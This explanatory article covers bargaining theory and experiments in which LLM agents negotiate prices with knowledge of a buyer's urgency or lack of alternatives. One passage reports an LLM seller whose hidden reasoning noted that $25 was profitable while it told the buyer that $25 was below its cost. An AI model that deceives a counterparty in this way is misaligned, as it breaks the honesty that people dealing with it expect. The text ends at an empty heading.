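# How LLM supplier agents use knowledge of a buyer's urgency or lack of alternatives in price negotiation

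## The negotiation and what a supplier can know

Suppliers and business buyers often settle a price by haggling. Both want a deal, because the goods are worth more to the buyer than they cost the supplier. They disagree about the price, because every extra dollar the buyer pays goes to the supplier. What one side knows about the other can determine who gets the better price. A supplier who learns that the buyer's assembly line has stopped, or that no other firm makes the part, would expect to charge more.

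Companies have begun to hand this haggling to agents built on large language models (LLMs), programs that read and write text and can take actions such as placing an offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which negotiates small contracts with thousands of suppliers through agents from the company Pactum. Knowing a buyer's weakness does not reliably help an LLM agent get a better price. In several experiments the informed agents fail to profit from what they know, and some get a worse price than uninformed ones, though under other rules informed agents do profit.

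### One price and its limits

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house sale. The owner will accept no less than £50,000 and the buyer will pay no more than £70,000, so any price in between leaves both better off. Economists call these limits reservation prices, meaning the most a buyer will pay or the least a supplier will accept before walking away. The £20,000 gap between them is the surplus, the total gain from the sale, and the price determines how the two sides split it.

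A smaller example is easier to calculate with. A supplier can make a machine part for $60, and the part is worth $100 to a buyer. If neither has anyone else to deal with, the supplier's reservation price s is $60, the buyer's reservation price b is $100, and the surplus b − s is $40. At a price p the supplier gains p − s and the buyer gains b − p. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, divide each gain by the surplus to get a surplus share:

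supplier's share = (p − s) / (b − s)

buyer's share = (b − p) / (b − s)

The two add up to one. (Shares also make it possible to compare a negotiation over table salt with one over a car.)

Now suppose a rival supplier has quoted $80 for the same part. The buyer's outside option is what it gets if this negotiation fails, also called its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). This option was worth nothing before the quote, but now the buyer can gain $20 by buying from the rival, so it will not pay more than $80 here. In general, the most the buyer will pay is b = v − o, where v is the value of the part to the buyer and o is the gain from the outside option.

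| | Formula | No rival quote | Rival quote of $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain from its outside option | o | $0 | $20 |
| Buyer's reservation price | b = v − o | $100 | $80 |
| Surplus | b − s | $40 | $20 |
| Supplier's share at a price of $75 | (p − s) / (b − s) | 37.5% | 75% |

The quote halves the amount the buyer and supplier are bargaining over, though the part's value and production cost stay the same. A price of $75, which was a modest result for the supplier, is now a very good one, and a price of $90 is no longer possible.

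Urgency is how much the buyer loses with each further round or day without a deal. Economists usually represent it with a discount factor δ, a number below 1 that multiplies the gain once for every round of delay. In Liang and Xu's experiments, a party that agrees in round t receives δ^(t−1) times its profit. If δ = 0.9 and the buyer has no rival quote, a price of $80 gives the buyer $20 in the first round but only 0.9² × 20 = $16.20 in the third, so the buyer would rather pay $83 at once than $80 two rounds later. At δ = 0.5, the third-round gain is only $5, and the buyer would rather pay anything below $95 at once. A buyer can also reduce its urgency before the talks start. Muthoo gives the example of a firm that stockpiles finished goods before a wage negotiation so that a strike would hurt it less.

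Urgency alone does not change the reservation price. Even the buyer with δ = 0.5 refuses to pay $101 in any round. In practice, though, urgency can make an alternative less valuable. Suppose the rival's $80 part would arrive two rounds later. At δ = 0.9 that option is worth $16.20 today, so the buyer's reservation price with the first supplier is $83.80. At δ = 0.5 the reservation price is $95, close to the $100 it would be with no alternative.

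### The order of moves

Most of the research uses alternating offers, which Rubinstein (1982) analysed in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. One side proposes a division, and the other either accepts or rejects it and continues bargaining. Experimenters add a limit on length. Bergemann and colleagues have the seller post a list price and then allow up to ten rounds. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) allows two, four or six messages, the last of which can only accept or reject. The two-message version is therefore a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

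*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses the other scheme, in which both agents write down a price at the same time in each of up to six rounds. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint, so a bid of $84 and an ask of $76 give a price of $80.

The scheme affects what a supplier can do with its knowledge. A supplier who knows that b is $100 and makes the only offer can ask $99, and the buyer then either accepts a gain of one dollar or gets nothing. Under the midpoint rule, an ask of $99 succeeds only if the buyer bids at least $99 in the same round, and an extra dollar on the ask adds only fifty cents to the price.

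### What there is to know

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiator's hidden position by its reservation price, the payoff from its outside option, its urgency, and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A supplier could learn any of these, but the buyer's reservation price is the most directly useful because it is the ceiling on what the supplier can charge. A supplier that learns the buyer has no rival quote can rule out a ceiling of $80, but it can infer a ceiling of $100 only if it also knows what the part is worth to the buyer. It can infer little about the ceiling from the buyer's urgency, but a good deal about what the buyer would pay to avoid another round.

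The experiments cover these unevenly. Liang and Xu, Zhang and colleagues, and Erdogan and colleagues all set the payoff from a failed negotiation to zero. No agent in those experiments has an alternative, so none can discover that the other side lacks one. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead tell each agent that it can always trade on the open market at its own reservation price, so its alternative and its limit are the same.

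A supplier's knowledge can also vary in certainty. It has certain knowledge when it receives the buyer's true figure, and a hint when it receives information that shifts its estimate without settling it. The bargaining experiment of Erdogan and colleagues includes both. Every agent knows its own figure and knows that costs and values are spread evenly between $20 and $100. In the least informative condition it knows nothing else, so a supplier with a cost of $60 faces an even chance that no profitable price exists. In the middle condition the agent also reads that a verifier has confirmed that a profitable price exists, so the buyer's limit must lie between $60 and $100, with an average of $80. In the full condition the supplier reads the buyer's exact limit, $100. Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison, giving the agent either the correct probabilities for the other side's position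 or the position itself.

Whether the buyer knows what the supplier knows also matters. When Erdogan and colleagues inform only one agent, they do not tell the other that they have done so. Miceli-Barone and colleagues likewise give their uninformed agents a price range for the opponent but do not warn them that the opponent knows their limit. A buyer in that position has no particular reason to be on its guard.

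### What a hint is worth as evidence

Suppose the supplier believes, from past business, that 30% of its buyers have no rival quote. During the talks, this buyer says it would really like to place the order today. Buyers without a rival quote say this 70% of the time, and buyers with one say it 20% of the time. How sure should the supplier now be that this buyer has no rival quote?

Out of 100 buyers, 30 have no alternative, and 21 of them make the remark. The other 70 have a rival quote, and 14 of them make it. The supplier has therefore heard something that 35 buyers in 100 would say, and 21 of those 35 have no alternative, which is 60%. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols, with N for "no alternative" and R for "the remark":

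P(N | R) = P(R | N) P(N) / [P(R | N) P(N) + P(R | not N) P(not N)]

= (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6

The strength of a hint is the ratio of the two rates, here 0.7 to 0.2, or 3.5. If every buyer in the trade made such remarks, the hint would give the supplier no information. A second, independent remark of equal strength would raise the probability to 84%. The supplier should also update when a buyer makes no such remark. Only 9 of the 65 buyers in that group lack an alternative, so the estimate should fall to about 14%.

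A supplier cannot set a price from the 0.6 probability alone, and an ask above $80 still loses the sale to four in ten of these buyers. The calculation also assumes that buyers make the remark without thinking about its effect. The 70% figure will change once they realise that the remark costs them money.

### How an LLM comes to be the supplier

The system prompt assigns an LLM its role in a negotiation and gives it some figures. The LLM has no factory or deadline outside that role. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use a typical prompt, which contains the role, a description of the item, a short persona, the agent's reservation price, and a sentence or two on what the agent knows about the other side's reservation price. To turn an uninformed supplier into an informed one, they change only the last part, replacing a range with a single number.

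The agent's reply has a hidden part and a public part. In the same experiment the agent first writes one to three sentences of strategy that its opponent never sees, then a message, an action and a price that go to the opponent. The hidden part lets researchers compare what an agent worked out with what it told the other side. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce, a seller with a cost of $22.40 noted privately that an offer of $25 would bring a profit of $2.60, and then told the buyer that $25 was below its cost. (It did not help. The seller went on to refuse $26, and both got nothing.)

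Researchers also try to separate binding offers from talk. "I could see us somewhere around $80" might be an offer or just thinking aloud, and software cannot score a negotiation when that is unclear. Bergemann and colleagues therefore have their agents act through tool calls, which are commands that the simulation carries out. One command places an offer, another accepts or rejects an offer, and a third sends a message. Liang and Xu let agents write freely alongside formal offers and used another LLM to extract the agreed terms from the conversation.

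Two features of this arrangement affect how much we can trust the results. First, a model can violate the reservation price in its prompt. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Second, Bergemann and colleagues' prompts include expert advice on opening offers and concessions, whereas Liang and Xu's describe the game without suggesting a strategy. Similar models may bargain differently in the two studies just because of the prompts.

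A round between two LLMs takes seconds, while the firm behind the agent loses money by the day. Liang and Xu therefore distinguish the patience stated in the prompt, which the principal (the person or firm the agent represents) can set freely, from the principal's real cost of delay. Their agents also see both sides' discount factors at the start, so the experiment tests whether LLMs respond to stated urgency, not whether they can detect it.

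### Where the knowledge comes from

In most experiments, the experimenter puts information about the buyer in the supplier agent's prompt. A company could do the same with whatever its sales staff already know about a buyer.

A supplier agent can also learn about a buyer from sales records. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test environment, built at the software company Salesforce, in which LLM agents search sales databases and read call transcripts. One task is to check a potential customer's budget, authority to buy, need and timeline. Budget bears on the buyer's limit and timeline on its urgency, so an agent with access to such records may start a negotiation with hints about both.

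The third source is the buyer. A buyer's agent needs to know its principal's limit so that it knows when to walk away. Erdogan and colleagues give the case of a user who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The agent needs the second figure, which a seller would also like to have. Test prompts also give agents private limits. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent shopping for a bicycle listed at $800 has a private budget of $720 that can stretch to $750. A seller's agent in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) has a car to sell for $15,000, a secret minimum of $12,000, and an order not to reveal that the owner is motivated. These secrets are in the same text the agent uses to write its messages. The text may not need to include a number for the buyer's limit to leak, since Alavi and Nozari (2026) found in *When Agents Shop for You* that the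 way an agent shops can reveal what its principal would pay.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), LLM agents traded real goods for 69 employees. An LLM interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices, and the answers went into a custom prompt for that person's agent. The agents then traded without asking anyone's approval and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one of the parallel runs, a buyer's agent advertised for a bicycle and said it could spend up to $100. A seller's agent offered an old folding bike for $75 and sold it for $65. The seller's agent did not visibly use the budget, which was a strong hint about what the buyer would pay. The case proves little, however, because a budget is not the same as what the buyer would have paid for that particular bike, which needed repairs.

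### The kinds of evidence

Bargaining theory provides a benchmark for what a supplier with a given piece of knowledge should gain from a buyer who reasons equally well. Controlled experiments between LLM agents change what one agent knows and hold everything else fixed, which is the cleanest way to test whether that knowledge changes the price. Tournaments and training runs can show which bargaining habits earn the most when success is measured by profit. Tests of buyer agents measure how well they keep a weakness hidden. Data from people and real markets can show whether the same things happen when the buyer really is short of time and spending its own money, which no prompt can settle.

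## Theory: what knowledge of the buyer is worth to a supplier

### One final offer

In the simplest case the supplier makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The part from the running example costs it $60 to make. A buyer will pay up to $80 if it has the rival quote and up to $100 if it has none, and the supplier cannot tell which kind of buyer it faces. (Assume that a buyer who gains nothing either way accepts. The supplier could make sure of this by taking a cent off.)

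The supplier should ask either $80 or $100, because any price in between loses the buyers who have another quote and undercharges the rest. At $80 every buyer accepts and the supplier earns $20. At $100 it earns $40, but only if the buyer has no alternative. If μ is the probability that the buyer has none, the expected profit at $100 is $40μ. The two expected profits are equal at μ = 0.5, and above that the supplier should ask $100.

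The supplier first estimated a 30% chance that the buyer had no alternative, which calls for a price of $80. When the buyer said it would really like to place the order today, the estimate rose to 60%. The supplier should now ask $100, which brings an expected profit of $24 and loses four sales in ten. If it knew for certain that this buyer had no alternative, it would ask the same $100 and earn $40 every time.

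A supplier that takes the remark into account earns an average of $21.40 per buyer, $1.40 more than if it ignored the remark. Of 100 buyers, 35 make the remark and bring in an average of $24 each, while the other 65 still pay $80 and bring in $20 each. If the supplier knew every buyer's position for certain, it would earn an average of $26 (30% of buyers at $40 and 70% at $20). That is $6 more than it would earn by ignoring the remark, so the gain from the remark is less than a quarter of the gain from certainty.

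A weaker hint can be worth nothing. If buyers without a quote were only twice as likely to make the remark, the estimate would rise from 30% to 46%, and the supplier should still ask $80. An agent that doesn't change its price after a weak hint may therefore be pricing correctly.

All of this assumes that the supplier makes the offer. If the buyer makes the only offer, the supplier should accept anything above $60 and refuse anything below it, so knowing the buyer's limit does not help.

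### Taking turns with a buyer in a hurry

Most negotiations allow a reply. Rubinstein's model of alternating offers sets no limit on the number of rounds. The supplier's discount factor is dS and the buyer's is dB, and both sides know both. Let x be the supplier's share of the surplus when the supplier makes the offer, and y the buyer's share when the buyer makes it. A buyer who refuses can get y one round later, which is worth dB·y today, so the supplier has to leave it that much and no more. The buyer reasons about the supplier in the same way:

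x = 1 − dB·y

y = 1 − dS·x

Putting the second line into the first gives the share of a supplier who opens:

x = (1 − dB) / (1 − dS·dB)

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a proof that this is the only possible outcome between bargainers who ignore threats the other side would not carry out.

With both factors at 0.9, the supplier's share is 0.53 and the price is $81.05. If the buyer is in a hurry and dB falls to 0.6, the share rises to 0.87 and the price to $94.78. The buyer accepts this price in the first round. If it refused, it could gain $8.70 a round later, which is worth $5.22 to it today, the same as its gain from paying $94.78. The buyer's urgency therefore raises the price by almost $14, even though the buyer never waits.

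In this model, urgency still matters between LLM agents, even though their rounds take seconds. As rounds get shorter, both factors approach 1 and the advantage of making the first offer disappears, but the split continues to depend on the ratio of the two sides' losses from delay. If the factors of 0.9 and 0.6 apply to a day and the agents exchange offers every few seconds, the supplier's share is 83%, which gives a price of about $93.

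The form of the delay cost matters a great deal, though. A discount factor removes a percentage of the gain, whereas a stopped assembly line costs its owner the same amount each day whatever the final price. Rubinstein solved this version too. If a round of delay costs the buyer $2 and the supplier $1, a supplier who makes the first offer gets the entire surplus and the price is $100. If the two costs are swapped, the supplier gets $1 and the price is $61. In this model, a supplier would only need to know which side loses more per round. Real bargainers are unlikely to respond so sharply to a difference of a dollar, which is a reason to trust the direction of these predictions more than their size.

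Rubinstein's formula also requires the supplier to know how urgent the buyer's need is. Fanning (2021), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, describes what Abreu and colleagues found in 2015 when one side's patience is secret. They allow a very small probability that either side is a stubborn type who never moves from its first demand. The parties then agree at once, on the terms they would have reached if the secretive side were known to be as patient as it could possibly be. A supplier who thinks the buyer's factor could be either 0.9 or 0.6 would get about $80, and a supplier who knows it is 0.6 would get about $93. Here even a strong hint of urgency is worth nothing until it becomes certain knowledge. (Without the stubborn types, the model has many equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies and beliefs in which neither side would gain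 by changing its plan. It then makes no single prediction.)

### When a missing alternative matters

A supplier that can dictate the price gains $20 from learning that the buyer has no rival quote, because it can charge $100 instead of $80. A supplier that has to take turns making offers gains much less, because the buyer can refuse and make a counteroffer, which helps the buyer whether or not it has a rival quote.

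Economists call the general rule the outside-option principle, which says that an alternative changes the price only if it is better than what the party would get by bargaining. With both factors at 0.9, a buyer without a quote gains $18.95 by bargaining. If the buyer has a rival quote of $90, accepting it would bring a gain of only $10, so its threat to leave is not credible and the price stays at $81.05. A quote of $80 would bring a gain of $20, slightly more than bargaining, so the supplier has to match the quote but does not have to beat it, and the price is $80.

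The supplier therefore gains about a dollar when the buyer lacks the $80 quote, and this gain shrinks toward zero as rounds get shorter. The quote matters far more if the buyer is in a hurry, because bargaining alone would then bring the buyer only $5.22. The table compares prices under different rules, with the supplier's discount factor at 0.9 and both sides fully informed.

| Rules | Price if the buyer has an $80 quote | Price if it has no alternative | Supplier's gain from the missing quote |
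|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier makes one final offer | $80 | $100 | $20 |
| Taking turns, patient buyer (dB = 0.9) | $80 | $81.05 | $1.05 |
| Taking turns, urgent buyer (dB = 0.6) | $80 | $94.78 | $14.78 |
| Buyer makes one final offer | $60 | $60 | $0 |

An informed supplier who settles at $81 has given up $19 if it was making a final offer, and nothing if it was taking turns making offers with a patient buyer. So we can't tell from the price alone whether an LLM agent has wasted its knowledge.

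An older way of calculating the price first credits each side with the value of its alternative and then splits the rest equally. A buyer with an $80 quote would get $20 plus half of the remaining $20 and so pay $70, while a buyer with no alternative would pay $80. The lack of a quote would then be worth $10 to the supplier. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this method's predictions against those of the outside-option principle and reported that the principle performed well in comparison.

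The principle depends on when a party can leave. In the version above, a buyer can take its alternative only after refusing an offer, so the supplier always has a last chance to keep the sale. Shaked studied deals made quickly by telephone, where a party can make an offer and hang up if the other side refuses. He found several equilibria, and in only some of them does the other side believe the threat that an offer is final.

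### Opening high and coming down

None of these cases gives the supplier a reason to open high and then concede. When both sides know everything, the supplier names the right price and the buyer accepts it. Concessions make sense when the supplier is unsure what the buyer will pay.

A slightly different example shows why. No buyer has an alternative now, but the part is worth $100 to 60% of buyers and $80 to the other 40%. The supplier can make two offers, one per round, and the buyer can only accept or refuse. The buyer is urgent, with dB = 0.5, and the supplier has dS = 0.9.

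We can work backwards from the second round. If the $100 buyers have all bought in the first round, then only $80 buyers are left, and the supplier will ask $80. A $100 buyer can see this coming. By waiting it would gain $20 a round late, which is worth $10 today, so it will accept any first price up to $90. The supplier opens at $90, sells to the $100 buyers, and then drops to $80 for the rest:

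expected profit = 0.6 × $30 + 0.4 × 0.9 × $20 = $25.20

This beats the $24 from a single price of $100 and the $20 from a single price of $80. Economists call the method screening. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives the rule for any number of rounds. At each price, a buyer who is only just willing to accept must do equally well by waiting for the next price. Here that gives a price of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $80 = $90.

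Sales manuals also recommend a high opening, usually because it works as an anchor. In screening, a high opening helps the supplier learn what the buyer is willing to pay. The supplier lowers the price after a refusal because the refusal is evidence that this buyer values the part at $80, not as a gesture of goodwill. Every buyer would refuse an opening of $150, so it would waste a round without raising the final price.

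A supplier that knows the buyer's limit for certain should therefore behave differently from one that has only a hint. If it makes all the offers and knows that the part is worth $100 to this buyer, it should ask $100 and hold that price. A refusal tells it nothing new about the buyer's limit, so it has no reason to come down. Lowering the price in steps makes sense when the supplier is guessing at the limit, but loses money when it already knows it.

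Screening also requires an impatient buyer. With discount factors dB and dS, the expected profit from the two falling prices is 24 − 12dB + 8dS dollars, which is more than $24 only if dB is less than two thirds of dS. If both factors are 0.9, the $100 buyers would pay at most $82 in the first round, and the expected profit would be $20.40.

### Why a supplier may be unable to hold its price

The supplier does worse when there are more rounds and less time between them. Buyers who would pay $100 know that a lower price is coming soon and lose almost nothing by waiting. Ronald Coase conjectured that such a seller would have to open near the lowest price that any buyer would pay, and Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved a version of this in 1986. In the example with two kinds of buyer, the supplier would open at about $80 and earn about $20.

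The estimate of 60% is then worth nothing, and so is an estimate of 95% if offers are frequent enough. Knowing the buyer's value for certain is still worth $20, because the buyer then has no lower price to wait for. Two LLM agents that can exchange dozens of offers before the delay costs either firm a cent come close to meeting the conjecture's conditions.

The supplier could escape by committing to a price of $100 and never lowering it, but the buyer has to believe this. Once a buyer has refused, both sides know that the supplier would rather sell at $80 than not sell at all. Binmore and colleagues, like the economist Thomas Schelling, doubt that bargainers can often bind themselves. A limit on the number of rounds, which most experiments with LLM agents have, partly solves the problem. A supplier who is sure to have the last word is back to making one final offer when the last round comes.

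Rival quotes change the result again. In the screening example, the $80 buyers waited for the second round because they had no other supplier. A buyer whose limit is $80 because a rival has quoted $80 would leave at once, since it can gain $20 from the rival today and at most $20 from the supplier next round.

Board and Pycia (2014), in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, worked out what happens when every buyer has some alternative. Suppose that 40% of buyers have a quote of $80 and the other 60% have a quote of $99. The supplier opens at $99, and the buyers with $80 quotes leave immediately. Anyone still bargaining in the second round must then have a $99 quote, so the supplier would have no reason to go below $99. Buyers with $99 quotes can see this, so they buy in the first round. The supplier never lowers its price and earns an expected $23.40. In the only equilibrium,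 the supplier charges the price it would choose if it could make only a single, final offer.

This result is odd because the supplier does better when every buyer has at least a bad alternative. A buyer with a slightly useful alternative cannot credibly wait for a better price, while a buyer with nowhere else to go can. The result is also fragile. Fanning notes that if some buyers have no alternative at all, as in the running example, the model has several equilibria. In some the supplier holds a high price, and in others the price is low and falls. *Coasian Bargaining with An Arriving Outside Option* (Hwang and Li, 2013) instead lets the alternative arrive at a random time rather than being available from the start. When offers are frequent, the opening price then falls back to the most that the buyer who values the good least would pay. A quote the buyer already has and a quote that might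 arrive at any time therefore have opposite effects on the supplier's price.

Fanning's own model also lets the buyer make demands, and again includes a tiny probability that either side is stubborn. The supplier can still choose a price and hold it, but only up to a ceiling. Measured above the supplier's cost, the ceiling is the larger of the lowest outside option and half the lowest value that any buyer places on the good. With the $80 and $99 quotes, every buyer values the part at $40 above cost and the lowest outside option is $1, so the ceiling is $20 above cost, or $80. The hint therefore no longer brings the supplier extra profit once the buyer can make demands.

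### What an informed supplier should gain

In most of the literature, "the informed side" is the party that knows its own value or cost, which the other party does not know. In the experiments on LLM agents, the informed supplier knows the buyer's limit as well as its own, so theorems about "the informed side" can be misleading here.

Samuelson's 1984 theorem is an example. It shows that a seller who knows the quality of a good can end up with nothing, whatever the bargaining rules, when quality affects what the good is worth to both sides. Suppose the good is worth between $0 and $100 to the seller, with every value equally likely, and always worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer. Trade would always benefit both. But only sellers who value the good at less than $60 would accept a price of $60. Their goods are worth $30 to them on average and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer should refuse to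 pay $60. The same happens at every other price, and Ausubel and colleagues show that no set of rules can produce any trade. The theorem does not cover a supplier who has learned the buyer's limit, since that knowledge does not change what the good is worth.

Grossman and Perry's 1986 result is closer, but in their model only the buyer knows how large the surplus is. The two sides take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. Under a strict definition of equilibrium, buyers with the most to gain accept the supplier's first offer. Those in the middle make a counteroffer that the supplier accepts, and those with the least to gain make one they know it will refuse, to show that they can wait. The supplier needs this sorting because it doesn't know the buyer's value. If it did, a buyer with a lot to gain could no longer benefit from being mistaken for one with little.

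For the scheme in which both sides write down a price at once and trade at the midpoint, we can calculate what a supplier should gain. Take costs and values spread evenly between $20 and $100, and a single round. Ausubel and colleagues describe an equilibrium, due to Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which both sides shade their prices. Converted to this range, the rules are:

supplier's ask = (2/3)s + $26.67

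buyer's bid = (2/3)b + $13.33

A supplier with a cost of $60 asks $66.67, a buyer with a limit of $100 bids $80, and they trade at the midpoint, $73.33. If the supplier learns the buyer's limit and the buyer keeps bidding as before, the supplier can predict the $80 bid and ask $80 too. The price rises to $80, and the supplier's share of the $40 between its cost and the buyer's limit rises from 33% to 50%. Knowing the limit also lets the supplier make some sales it would otherwise lose. A buyer with a limit of $76 bids $64, which is below the usual ask of $66.67, but an informed supplier can ask $64 and make $4.

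But the supplier also needs to know how the buyer bids, and can't tell that from the limit alone. A supplier who learns that the limit is $100 and asks $95 sells nothing if the buyer bids less than that. Even when both sides know both limits, they can settle on any price from $60 to $100 if they make their offers simultaneously. If each expects the other to offer $75, neither can do better than offering $75, and the same is true of $65 or $90.

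### What the theory leaves open about LLM agents

These calculations assume that both sides reason perfectly and know that the other does too. They also assume common knowledge of the probabilities and discount factors, so the buyer knows what the supplier believes. The experiments usually break the second assumption by informing one agent without telling the other. An unsuspecting buyer may bargain as it would against an ignorant supplier, which should help the informed supplier. But the supplier then has to predict what such a buyer will do, and an equilibrium calculation does not provide that prediction. The models above also leave out bluffing through talk, since the parties communicate only through offers, refusals and departures.

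Binmore and colleagues exclude bargaining skill from their subject and say the theory offers little more than background to anyone writing a practical manual. An LLM's ability to find the right opening price, and to keep to it when the other agent complains, is part of that skill, so the theory does not cover it.

Matching prices to a formula is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) compared agents running on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model now several generations old, with Rubinstein's formula. They described the agents as patient or busy instead of giving them discount factors, then inferred the factors from the prices. But if both sides have the same factor d, the formula gives a supplier who makes the first offer a share of 1/(1 + d) of the surplus. Some value of d fits any share between one half and one, so a single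 price in that range cannot contradict the formula. A better test is whether the share stays the same when the supplier's cost changes, and Deng and colleagues found that it roughly did. They present their results as a proof of concept rather than an assessment of any particular model.

Agents can also match a predicted split while missing the reasoning behind it. Under Rubinstein's assumptions, the supplier accounts for the cost of delay in its first offer, and the buyer accepts it. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, where the buyer also had private information about demand, equilibrium play would have taken 1.25 rounds on average. The LLM agents took 2.98, and the delay cost them 21% to 34% of the surplus they could have shared.

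## Theory: when a buyer can hide or bluff

The supplier's 60% estimate came from a remark the buyer made without thinking about its effect. A more careful buyer can keep quiet about its position (concealment) or lie about it (a bluff). The obvious bluff for a buyer with no alternative is "I have another quote for $80", because the supplier will ask $80 instead of $100 if it believes the claim.

### Claims that cost nothing

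Suppose 100 buyers all say they would like to place the order today, and the supplier estimates that 60 have no alternative and 40 have a rival quote. The supplier can't check whether a buyer has a quote, and there is no penalty for lying. If the supplier believed every buyer who claimed to have a quote, the 60 without one would claim to have one too and save $20 each. So all 100 make the claim, and the supplier still estimates a 60% chance that any given buyer has no alternative. It asks $100, the same price it would ask if no buyer claimed to have a quote.

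Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when a listener can believe them, using the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. The employer can take her word about her ability if she would be miserable in a job that is too hard for her, but not if she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability. Haggling over a price resembles the second case, because every buyer, whatever its limit, wants the supplier to think that limit is low.

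In intermediate cases, where a speaker's interests partly match the listener's, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker will report only a rough range. An applicant who wants to seem slightly abler than she is can't credibly state an exact level, but she may be able to credibly say "high" or "low", because exaggerating would then mean overstating her ability by more than she wants to. By contrast, a buyer haggling over a single price would want to understate the most they would pay, all the way down to the supplier's cost.

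*Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) proves a general result for a single good. The buyer and seller each have private information and exchange any fixed number of free messages, after which the seller posts a price. Whatever they say, both sides do exactly as well as in an equilibrium where the messages carry no information, even when honest talk would help both. In one example, the buyer values the good at $100, $50 or $10, and a plan for partly revealing this value would raise the seller's expected profit from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70. The plan fails because a $50 buyer gains nothing by following it but expects to gain $24 by lying.

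Talk becomes useful when there is more to discuss than the price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a dealer with one car, whose colour the buyer doesn't yet know. Half the buyers are thrifty and will take only their favourite colour, while the other half will pay more and care little about colour. If buyers name their favourite colour first, the dealer's expected profit rises from $8 to $9 and the buyer's expected gain from $0.50 to $2. Buyers have no reason to lie, because naming the wrong colour would not get them a better deal.

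A free claim can also be informative if it might end the talks. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) argued in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* that free claims can affect a negotiation. A small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose 40% of suppliers have a cost of $60 and 60% have a cost of $85, and the buyer can't tell which it faces. Suppose also that the two sides split the apparent surplus equally after talking.

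Suppose a buyer with no alternative claims to have an $80 quote. A supplier whose cost is $60 would sell to it for $70, but one whose cost is $85 would give up, so the buyer's expected gain is 0.4 × $30 = $12. If the buyer admits that it has no quote, it pays the first supplier $80 or the second $92.50. Its expected gain is then 0.4 × $20 + 0.6 × $7.50 = $12.50, so it tells the truth. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) found a similar trade-off among online sellers. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell.

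### A bluff that costs $5

Now suppose bluffing costs the buyer $5, because the supplier might discover the bluff or because inventing a quote takes time. Buyers who really have a quote can mention it for free, and always do. The supplier again makes one final offer.

If no buyer bluffed, the supplier would believe every claim and ask $80, so a bluff would gain $20 − $5 = $15 and every buyer without a quote would want to try it. If they all bluffed, the estimate would stay at 0.6, the supplier would ask $100, and each bluff would waste $5. In equilibrium, then, these buyers bluff only some of the time. Let q be the probability that a buyer without a quote bluffs. After hearing the claim, the supplier's estimate that the buyer has no alternative is

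0.6q / (0.6q + 0.4)

The supplier is willing to ask either $80 or $100 only when this equals 0.5, as the previous section showed. That requires 0.6q = 0.4, so q = 2/3. Let r be the probability that the supplier gives way and asks $80 after the claim. A buyer without a quote gains nothing by staying silent and paying $100, so it is willing to do either only if a bluff also gains nothing on average:

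20r − 5 = 0, so r = 1/4

| Out of 100 buyers | Number | Price asked | Supplier's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative, silent | 20 | $100 | $800 |
| No alternative, bluffing | 40 | $80 one time in four, otherwise $100 | $1,400 |
| Rival quote, says so | 40 | $80 one time in four, otherwise $100 | $200 |

The supplier earns $24 per buyer, the same as when claims were free and it ignored them. The buyers gain nothing on average either. Giving way brings the supplier ten extra sales with a surplus of $20 each, but the 40 bluffs cost $5 each, so the $200 of extra surplus equals the $200 spent on bluffing.

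Raising the cost of a bluff doesn't make buyers bluff less often in this equilibrium unless the cost exceeds $20. At $10, buyers would still bluff two times in three, but the supplier would give way half the time. Above $20, buyers stop bluffing because a bluff would cost more than they could gain from it. Buyers also bluff less when the supplier assigns a higher probability to their having no alternative. At a probability of 0.8, they bluff one time in four.

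*Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem for online shops that track their customers. A rich customer might buy a plain water bottle instead of a nicer one to avoid looking rich. The paper's formula for how often customers disguise themselves also gives two thirds with the figures above. But in its theorem the seller always charges the low price after a low signal, so every buyer would gain by bluffing every time. The supplier has to refuse the low price three times in four to keep the bluffing rate at two thirds.

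They also find that a seller can profit by promising to ignore some of what it learns. If the supplier could commit publicly to considering claims only one time in four, and to asking $100 otherwise, bluffing would again gain buyers nothing on average, so they could just as well be honest. The supplier would earn $32 per buyer when it considered claims and $24 when it didn't, or $26 on average. Buyers would need a way to check the promise, such as a data broker that publishes how often the seller requests data on its customers.

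### Waiting as a signal

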